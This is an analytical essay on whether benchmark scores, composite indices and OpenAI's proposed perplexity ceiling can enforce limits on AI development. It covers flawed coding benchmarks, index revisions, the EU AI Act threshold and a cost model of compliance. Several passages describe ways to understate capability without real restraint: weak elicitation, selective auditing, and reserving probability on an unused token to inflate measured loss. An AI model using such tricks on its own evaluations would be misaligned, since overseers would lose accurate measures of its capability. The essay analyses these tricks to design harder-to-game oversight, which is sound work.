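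The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company admitted what it had done only in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The first of the cars had gone on sale in America about seven years earlier.

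Volkswagen had a simpler incentive to manipulate its test results than an AI developer would have. It advertised its diesels as clean, so low emissions readings pleased both customers and regulators, whereas a developer with a low benchmark score loses some sales. The Volkswagen case is therefore stronger evidence that companies will manipulate tests than that AI developers would give up sales to do so.

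The engineers' method would also work for AI models already on sale. Outsiders could give a model real work in the best set-up they can build, and compare the results with what its published score predicts. They should also test rival models, as the engineers did with the BMW, because a score that understates what one company's model can do means little if every company's scores do so by as much. Outsiders could not test an unreleased model this way unless its developer gave them access.

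## Influence over which benchmarks count

A developer that can't lower its score on a test may still be able to get the test replaced with a different one. A commitment tied to a composite index needs a list of benchmarks, a weight for each and some way of updating both. A change to any of these can move a company over or under a limit even if its models stay the same.

The invented scores below show the effect of the weights alone. Two developers have one model each, and a lead cap forbids either model from scoring more than 2 points above the other.

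| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80 | 62 |
| Programming | 60 | 66 |
| Office work | 52 | 70 |
| Average, equal weights | 64 | 66 |
| Average, maths counting for half | 68 | 65 |
| Average, office work counting for half | 61 | 67 |

With equal weights, B leads by 2 points and both companies comply. If maths counts for half, A leads by 3 and is over the cap. If office work counts for half, B is over the cap by a larger margin. Dropping maths, perhaps because most models now do well at it, would leave A with 56 and B with 68.

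When it advertises, A wants maths to count for a lot. Under the cap, it wants office work to count for more, because that makes its model look weaker. Anthropic chose a convenient comparison when it launched Claude 3 Opus, but that affected only its own advertising. A company that helps choose a shared metric also changes the limits on its rivals.

### OpenAI withdraws two coding tests

In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. Developers soon quoted their scores on it at most major launches.

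In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes, for example because they required a function name that the bug report never mentioned.

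That comes to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent, and the record was already 80.9. But models could pass some of them by reproducing answers from their training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original problems or fixes, a sign that all three had been trained on some of them.

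OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and stood to gain from the switch. Earlier that month it had advertised a record score on SWE-bench Pro for GPT-5.3 Codex, while Anthropic held the record on SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety, an independent research organisation, switched its public dashboard to the new test as developers did, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Developers can therefore influence an outside evaluator's choice of test just by changing what they report.

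In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken.

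OpenAI found that roughly 30 percent of the coding benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some hidden tests accepted incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

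The second withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI's criticism of the first test was sincere, since OpenAI gave up a test it had promoted only five months before. But it gave up less than it would have in February, because the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and a test with scores that close to the maximum is of little use for advertising the next model.

### When a correct criticism helps the critic

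OpenAI is right that SWE-bench Verified rejects some correct answers, whatever its reasons for saying so. But a developer can still mislead with true criticisms by looking for only one kind of error.

On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 problems, a model passes 350, or 70 percent. Faulty tests have failed 40 correct answers and passed 40 wrong ones, so the errors cancel out. A developer can move the score in the direction it wants while making only accurate corrections. Auditing only the failures raises the score to 78 percent, and auditing only the passes lowers it to 62 percent.

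OpenAI's first audit concentrated on problems that its model often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict, but a poor way to find ones that are too lenient. A developer near a score ceiling would have a reason to look for lenient tests instead and leave the strict ones alone, because every correct answer that a faulty test rejects helps to keep its score down.

Independent replication would address much of the concern about a critic's motive. Reviewers with no stake in the result could audit a random sample of tasks, including ones that models pass, without knowing which company's model had passed which. If they found a similar rate of errors, the criticism would stand whoever made it. OpenAI's second audit came closer to this standard because its reviewers looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones, but OpenAI used its own filter to choose the tasks they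 saw. A programmer who separately audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15 to 24 percent of tasks were unsolvable, which supports the complaint but suggests a somewhat smaller problem.

The parties could also agree on what happens to a flawed benchmark before anyone knows the results. For example, they might agree to retire a benchmark once outside reviewers find that more than 10 percent of a random sample of its items are broken, and name the replacement when they sign. They could delay the switch until every party has released its next model. A company could still time a valid complaint to suit itself, but the consequences would already be set.

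### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath's errors

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI runs as a benchmark. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning the funding. It acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, far above the previous record.

In January 2025 Epoch explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3. It admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians writing the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on them.

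Epoch then arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the other problems than on these, its developer may have used the solutions. Epoch also publicly disclosed what OpenAI owned and could see, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* includes a notice of OpenAI's support.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. Under a restraint commitment, access would matter even without such training, because a company that holds the questions and answers can find out its score before anyone else. If the score were too high, the company could test again with less elicitation or delay the model's release until a rival had caught up.

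The benchmark also had many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal flaws in about a third of the problems. It released a second version a month later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones across all difficulty levels, or 42 percent of the original 350.

The correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar, according to a summary of Epoch's posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It might therefore have had little effect on a lead cap, but it could have pushed a model just below a score ceiling over the limit. A company with such a model would have had good reason to oppose the correction, or at least to ask for another round of review.

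Keeping the problems private protected them from accidental use in training, but it also kept most outsiders from looking for errors. About a year and a half passed between the launch and the warning. The coding benchmarks' tasks were public, so anyone could inspect them, but models could also learn them.

### Nine versions of an index in eleven months

Replacing tests can change a ranking much more than correcting them. Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. Its version history lists nine versions between January and November 2026, including four introduced in September. No test in the November version was in the January version in the same form.

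The January revision replaced several tests that had become too easy, and the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported at the time. Top scores would already have exceeded a ceiling of 60 agreed in December, but a month later every model would have been at least 10 points below it. The table shows how later revisions changed three models' scores.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 (August) | Version 4.3 (September) | Version 5.0 (October) |
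|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 53 | 49 |

The August figure comes from a post by Artificial Analysis (2026) on that month's update, and the September figures come from its post announcing version 4.3. The October figures come from a comparison that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 models. That comparison lists no test settings for the index, so different settings might explain part of the change.

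Under a ceiling of 60, Opus 5 would have been in breach in August and 9 points below the limit in September. Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal scores in September, but Astra led by 8 points a month later. If OpenAI had been limited to a 2-point lead over its best rival, and that rival was Fable 5.1, the benchmark's new version would have put it over the limit without any improvement in Astra.

The drafters might try to convert the limit whenever the index changed. But Astra gained 4 points between the last two versions of the index and Fable 5.1 lost 4, so a limit of 55 would become 59 based on Astra's scores or 51 based on Fable 5.1's. Averaging the change over many models would be fairer, though the companies could then argue about which models to include.

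Revisions to the index within a single week in September also affected Astra's position. Artificial Analysis's first assessment, which OODA Loop reproduced, described Astra's performance on the index as similar to its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.2 came out on 4 September, the day after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Artificial Analysis then put Astra 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and second to Fable 5.1. By 9 September, under version 4.3, Astra was 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first.

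Version 4.3 replaced only two tests, which together made up 15 percent of the index. On one of them, a harder test of work in a computer terminal, Astra scored 59.1 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 52.0. That test had a weight of 10 percent, so it alone gave Astra a 0.7-point advantage on the index. If a lead cap with no margin had been in force, a change of that size could have decided whether a release was allowed.

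Nothing suggests that OpenAI influenced these revisions, and the published reasons for them are sensible. Artificial Analysis wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to game. The private share of the index rose from 20 to 45 percent over the two updates. Artificial Analysis had delayed changes to keep the index stable during major launches, then decided that frontier models were improving too fast to keep waiting. That was reasonable for a buyers' guide, but if the index had determined who could release a model, every company near the limit would have tried to influence when it was updated.

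Smaller updates can also matter. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, but one version of Meta's Muse Spark gained 2.7 points, more than the margin of a 2-point cap. Artificial Analysis grades some of its tests with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using a panel of three to reduce any bias towards a grader's own model family. Parties to a commitment would therefore need to agree on the graders as well as the metric.

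### The threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a public authority responsible for updating the threshold for classifying general-purpose models as having *systemic risk*. Developers of these models have extra duties, including testing the models, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The duties are burdensome enough to give companies an interest in where the threshold is set, though they don't amount to a pause.

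A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Article 51 directs the European Commission to amend this threshold when necessary, and supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators, as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers granted by an existing law.

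The Commission can also add a model to the class even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII's criteria for this decision include the model's size, training data, number of users, and results on benchmarks and evaluations. The annex names no particular benchmark, and the Commission can amend the criteria.

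A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Low scores on respected benchmarks would support this argument, so the developer has an incentive to favour tests that are very hard or that focus on its model's weaknesses. A developer below the threshold has the same incentive, since high scores could lead the Commission to designate its model anyway.

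Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts appointed by the member states. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, should also engage with scientists, industry, civil society and other experts. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. AI companies can therefore argue for the benchmarks they prefer but have no vote on them.

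This procedure would make it much harder to change a metric just before a launch, but it would also make removing a bad one slow. SWE-bench Pro was recommended as a replacement, and the recommendation was retracted five months later. A delegated act naming the benchmark could have spent all of that time in its objection period.

### Lobbying over where the line falls

Companies have lobbied hard over rules of this kind. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in autumn 2023, the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha campaigned against binding rules for the models behind products such as chatbots. The governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct instead. The final law kept binding rules but reserved the heaviest duties for models above the threshold. GPT-4 was probably above it, and the models Mistral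 had released by then were below it.

That campaign shows that developers will try to influence where regulation begins when a broad rule would cover their own models. But it was mainly about whether binding rules should exist, and it doesn't show that Mistral chose the number.

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, briefly included benchmark performance in its threshold for regulation. It would have required safety measures for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for models that could be expected to perform about as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. A developer could have disputed which benchmarks were "commonly used", and one whose model was strong in maths but weak elsewhere would have had a lot to gain from excluding maths benchmarks.

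Legislators removed the benchmark clause later that year and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. Investors, startups and several large AI companies were lobbying against the bill at the time, but that does not prove they caused this change. The new test was easier to apply, since a company knows what it has spent on computing, but it no longer covered cheaper models that performed just as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. The benchmark clause might have covered some cheaper models, but probably not a specialised one with poor scores on general tests.

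## OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling on perplexity

Developers can argue over which benchmarks belong in an index, but they all train language models to predict text and measure how well the models do it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measurement to set common limits on AI development in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November 2026. The essay is the most concrete public proposal so far for a score ceiling, although it does not say where the ceiling should be.

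### The formula and OpenAI's figures

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Suppose the next three tokens of a text are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 percent. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which comes to 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30. For a text of N tokens, the cross-entropy loss L is the average:

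L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(next token), and perplexity = e^L.

The three tokens give a loss of 1.03 and a perplexity of 2.8, which means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity, and a lower loss is better.

The table shows OpenAI's figures with the perplexity each one implies, assuming natural logarithms. The fourth column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens.

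| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability | Ability that OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open maths problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company kept out of training. OpenAI had been giving its models open maths problems for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that after OpenAI moved to the model that scored 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear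 between 0.70 and 0.68, but he says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

He therefore proposes that developers commit not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other models check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

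A lower loss means a better model, so this score ceiling is a minimum loss. A developer bound by a limit of 0.70 could train a model to a loss of 0.72 but not to 0.68, so it would benefit from a higher measured loss. The limit would apply to development, so unreleased models would count.

### Advantages over benchmarks and compute limits

A company can measure a model's loss long before release, and can even forecast it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had used training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power to predict the model's final loss on internal code. A company under a limit would therefore usually know in advance whether an expensive training run would cross it, and could stop the run in time.

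Measuring the loss also takes very little elicitation. The tester feeds in the text and records the probabilities the model assigns to it, without tools, memory or a carefully written prompt. The harness settings that cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 to about a third have no close equivalent here. A tester could raise the loss somewhat by letting the model see less of the preceding text, but a rule could specify how much the model sees.

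Pachocki also argues that perplexity stays informative as benchmarks stop being useful. The benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and most modern tests would make little sense for those older models. OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout, but it measured GPT-2 on older texts than the ones it uses now, so the perplexity test has changed too.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also accounts for better methods. If a new technique halved the computation needed to reach any given loss, a company under a compute limit could train a model that would previously have taken twice the permitted computation. The same company under a loss limit would have to stop at the same loss as before, but would reach it with half the computation. Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee speaking personally, doubted that perplexity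 was exactly the right metric for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason.

Pachocki thinks that AI systems could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring is likely to improve. These advances would show up in a model's loss whether people or AI systems made them. A limit on loss would therefore cover the part of AI research automation that leads to better pretraining, which a programming benchmark might miss.

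### One text, two tokenizers

The first weakness Pachocki lists is that developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Their models also use different *tokenizers*, the programs that cut text into tokens, and this alone can change the published figure.

Suppose two models assign the same probability to a long passage, so each has a total loss of 800. The first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.80 per token. The second model's tokenizer uses longer tokens and produces only 750, which gives 1.07. A limit of 0.90 per token would stop the first model and allow the second, although they predict the passage equally well. A company close to the limit could move further from it by adopting a tokenizer with longer tokens.

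The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text. If the passage is 4,000 bytes long, both models have a loss of 0.20 per byte. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose a test that corrects for tokenizers when comparing models from different developers. Such corrections answer much of O'Shei's objection, in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (2026), that two equally capable models can show very different losses because their vocabularies differ.

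A per-byte score still depends on which text is used. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that a single perplexity figure is usually measured on held-out data that mix many kinds of language, and they built a benchmark that covers 546 of them. A model trained mainly on Python code will predict Python better than one trained mainly on novels, even if the second model is more capable overall.

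OpenAI's choice of text makes it especially difficult to compare its models with its rivals'. Its models may have learned the company's programming habits from other files that rivals' models have not seen. Anthropic's unreleased models would also be hard to test, because OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code and Anthropic is unlikely to share the models. A neutral organisation could keep a secret collection of new text and test every company's models on it. The companies would then have the same reasons to argue about the mix of text as about the weights in a composite index.

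Some evidence suggests that the choice of mixture matters less than one might fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Each mixture combined three datasets from after the models' training data was collected. Results on the three mixtures correlated strongly, though results on individual datasets did not always. A broad mixture should therefore be harder to dispute or exploit than one company's code. However, none of the models' developers had a reason to do badly on any of the texts.

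### What a limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed

A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the pretrained model. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step raises its capabilities drastically without lowering its perplexity. Companies have also made large gains through *post-training*, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools.

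A limit on loss could miss much of the progress in AI capabilities, judging by OpenAI's history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Over the same period, the ECI score of OpenAI's models rose from 125.8 to 153.8.

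If OpenAI had promised in 2023 not to go meaningfully below GPT-4's loss, it might have kept the promise and still made most of that 28-point gain, or two years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The limit would not have held AI at roughly GPT-4's level. It would have blocked GPT-4.5, whose loss was clearly lower, but allowed GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

The limit might have restrained OpenAI more in 2026, when pretraining was producing large gains, than in 2023, when OpenAI was about to rely on it much less. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with the loss falling a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and further in an internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes the graph as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

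Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He fitted an equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI score from its release date and the perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over this period, so about 52 percent of the usual progress would continue at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of AI progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. He adds that halving it might still be worthwhile.

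Whether a cap would slow progress by at most half depends on how companies would respond. Those that could no longer improve pretraining would probably move people and computing power to post-training, which would make the cap less effective. But developers of open-weight models often train them on the output of stronger commercial models, which were benefiting from better pretraining. Part of the 6.9 points may therefore have come from pretraining at other companies, in which case a cap on everyone could slow progress by more than half. Nineteen models are too few to settle this, particularly because newer models tend to have both better pretraining and better post-training, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

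### Doubts about OpenAI's graph

The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 may be partly an illusion. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, which raises the loss per token.

For example, if the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that had improved from 0.91 to 0.865 would still appear at 0.91 on an uncorrected graph. Pretraining would then have progressed more between 2023 and 2025 than the graph suggests, and a per-byte limit would have blocked some of the models that a per-token limit allowed. The historical test would be less damaging to the proposal, but it would show how much depends on correcting for the tokenizer.

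The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. One version of the criticism is that recent models have trained on more code, so their loss has fallen faster on code than on text in general. That would exaggerate the steep drop in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Ivanov got much the same result with code as with other text, which is evidence against this explanation for open-weight models but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's.

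OpenAI also admits that its held-out text is small. Suppose the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2. A test of 10,000 independent tokens would then have a standard error of 0.02, as wide as the whole window from 0.68 to 0.70. Tokens in a program are not independent, so the test would need considerably more of them for the same precision. Much of this error cancels out when two models are compared on the same test, but not when one model is checked against a fixed threshold.

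### Where on the scale the danger lies

Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He values it because earlier reductions led to new abilities, and stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, likewise said of the graph that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted this.

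This makes the limit hard to choose. If dangerous abilities appear at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 comes too late, and if they appear at 0.60, it imposes a long delay while there is still little to fear. Past results help little, because the drafters would be extrapolating to scores that no model has reached. A cautious drafter could set the limit just below the best existing model's score, since people have at least some experience of what models at that level can do.

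O'Shei would rather test models directly, in isolated environments, to see which tasks they complete and whether they respect limits on their access. He writes that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", meaning access to other software. Such tests measure dangerous behavior more directly, but a company can run them only once it has a model to test, and it can get a reassuring result by eliciting the model's abilities poorly. A limit on loss can be applied earlier and takes less skill to check. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, it could be useful to combine them.

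The last weakness Pachocki lists is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. Even a perfect predictor could not foresee every name a programmer will choose, so some loss will always remain. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 on OpenAI's text removes a third of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, but two thirds if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

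Limits at equal intervals, such as 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, might therefore permit a larger jump in capability at each step. This also qualifies the claim that perplexity does not saturate. Perplexity should stay useful longer than a benchmark that models can solve completely, but the differences between models will eventually become small compared with measurement error.

### Raising the loss without weakening the model

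A developer under the proposed limit would want its loss to look high. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, yet it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to every word containing that letter. He adds that companies might get away with less obvious tricks.

One such trick needs only a token that never appears in real text. If a company sets its model to always give that token 5 percent of the probability, the probability of every real token falls by 5 percent and the loss rises by 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.68 then measures 0.73, which is on the permitted side of a 0.70 limit. When the company deploys the model, it blocks the unused token, which restores the original model.

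An inspector who could see the full list of probabilities would notice this quickly. Moving work between the stages of training would be harder to challenge. Suppose a company leaves most code out of pretraining, measures a loss of 0.74 on a code test, and then teaches the model to program in what it calls post-training. The 0.74 is accurate for the pretrained model but is weak evidence about the finished one. Pachocki himself observes that new methods can blur the distinction between phases of training.

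A rule could require companies to measure every version of a model, including the finished one. But post-training often makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, because the model learns to answer questions instead of continuing documents. To find out how well the finished model can predict, an inspector might have to retrain it briefly on ordinary text. The result would then depend on how well the inspector did the retraining, which is the elicitation problem that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

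Perplexity still has an advantage over a task benchmark here. Careless testing can produce a low benchmark score, but someone usually has to act deliberately to produce a misleadingly high loss, such as by altering the probabilities or rearranging the training, and that leaves records and witnesses.

### Reactions from METR, rivals and critics

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, welcomed the publication and hoped other companies would follow. She called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI had not proposed a particular limit, and neither comment endorses one.

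Other developers have been more reserved. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The researchers' point is a good reason not to trust a model just because its score is low, but it is a weaker objection to the proposal, which treats a low score as a warning rather than a mark of quality.

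In an essay on pacing AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the metric a step towards a common measure of capability, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but complains that it has not named a specific alternative. He wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures, even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because the trend across each company's models would already be informative.

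Such figures would help outsiders see whether progress is speeding up, but they could not support a common limit. Each company could instead promise not to reduce the loss on its own text by more than, say, 10 percent from its present level. That would avoid having to compare losses between companies, but a company that was behind when it signed would be agreeing to stay behind, and few would accept those terms.

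OpenAI is also proposing a metric for a limit that would bind its competitors, who therefore have reason to ask how their own models would fare before agreeing to it. Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. This makes a purely self-serving motive less likely, but OpenAI still has an interest in where the limit is set.

### Altman and Brockman's post

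On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for shared standards among AI developers in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would cap how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, because people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could not begin to understand it. This cap could change over time. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

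The post describes perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ" and the most promising basis for such thresholds when used alongside other evaluations. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability* (how well people can observe what a model is doing) because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first. It can rank models that take the same test, but no score on it marks human intelligence, so a loss of 0.70 cannot be used to work out how far a model is ahead of people. A limit "relative to people" would need some other measurement, perhaps of how well experts can check a model's work.

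In his one-paragraph commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what OpenAI has committed itself to so far, because limits that have no starting value and can rise with the companies' confidence do not forbid anything yet. It is less fair to Pachocki's version, which would restrain developers once they agreed on a number and a milestone. Altman described the plan as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a message that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces.

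By early December 2026, most of those details were still missing. OpenAI had given no value for the first limit, and the window from 0.68 to 0.70 is only Pachocki's guess about where new abilities will appear. Neither post names anyone who would check the companies' figures or sets a penalty for crossing the limit. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its private code.

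OpenAI has also not explained how perplexity would combine with the other evaluations. Suppose an agreement sets one limit on perplexity and another on a test of hacking ability. If crossing either limit stops development, a company has to stay within both. If development stops only when a model crosses both, the company can continue by staying within whichever limit is easier to meet.

The milestone may be the hardest part to define. A successor to chain-of-thought monitoring could be a tool that catches 60 percent of misconduct in a test or one that catches 99 percent, and the result would depend on who designed the test. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. A company that has stopped at 0.70 and has its computers ready for the next training run would have a strong incentive to judge a new monitoring tool good enough.

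## Whether a published metric can bind a developer

Benchmarks, composite indices and perplexity all leave a developer some way to move the number without building a weaker model. A sceptic could argue that any published metric will fail for the same reason:

1. A published metric tells the developer what the overseer measures.
2. A developer that knows this can lower its score for less than real restraint would cost.
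3. Developers choose the cheaper way to comply.
4. So the developer lowers its score without restraining itself, and the metric no longer binds it.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, so anyone who thinks a metric can work has to reject one of them.

Publishing a metric almost by definition tells developers what is being measured, but knowing that is different from knowing how to fake the result. Nvidia knew the exact speed limit in the first chip controls and met it with chips that really were slower, not by faking the speed.

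The claim about preferences is too strong. More than half of the Pakistani taxpayers who would have gained by reporting less did not reduce what they reported, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks when no rule required it. But an agreement among rivals has to bind even its least scrupulous member, since the others won't stay slow for long while that member races. Amodei himself has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

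That leaves the claim about cost, which is true of some metrics and false of others.

### When restraint is the cheapest way to comply

Take a developer whose model scores above a limit. It can remove each excess point by real restraint, at a cost of r. Or it can use some method i that lowers only the score, which costs g_i (including any lost sales) plus an expected penalty. If p_i is the chance of getting caught and F_i is the fine per point, the metric binds when

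r ≤ g_i + p_i·F_i for every method i.

Restraint has to be the cheapest way to satisfy the metric. A single cheap method breaks the condition, however expensive the others are.

The condition can also hold for some points and not for others. Suppose restraint costs $18 million a point, while understating the score costs $4 million for the first point and $4 million more for each point after that, because large gaps are harder to explain. A developer that is eight points over the limit will understate by four points, since the fifth would cost $20 million, and cover the other four by restraint. If audits add an expected fine of $15 million a point, even the first point of understatement costs $19 million, so it is cheaper for the developer to cover all eight by restraint.

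When a developer runs its own tests, g can be close to zero. OpenAI's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by 25 points when it corrected two settings, so a company that wanted the lower score could have left them uncorrected. By contrast, a developer would have to act deliberately to raise a model's measured perplexity, and several people would have to conspire to pretend that a data centre training a model was serving customers.

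### Two results from strategic classification

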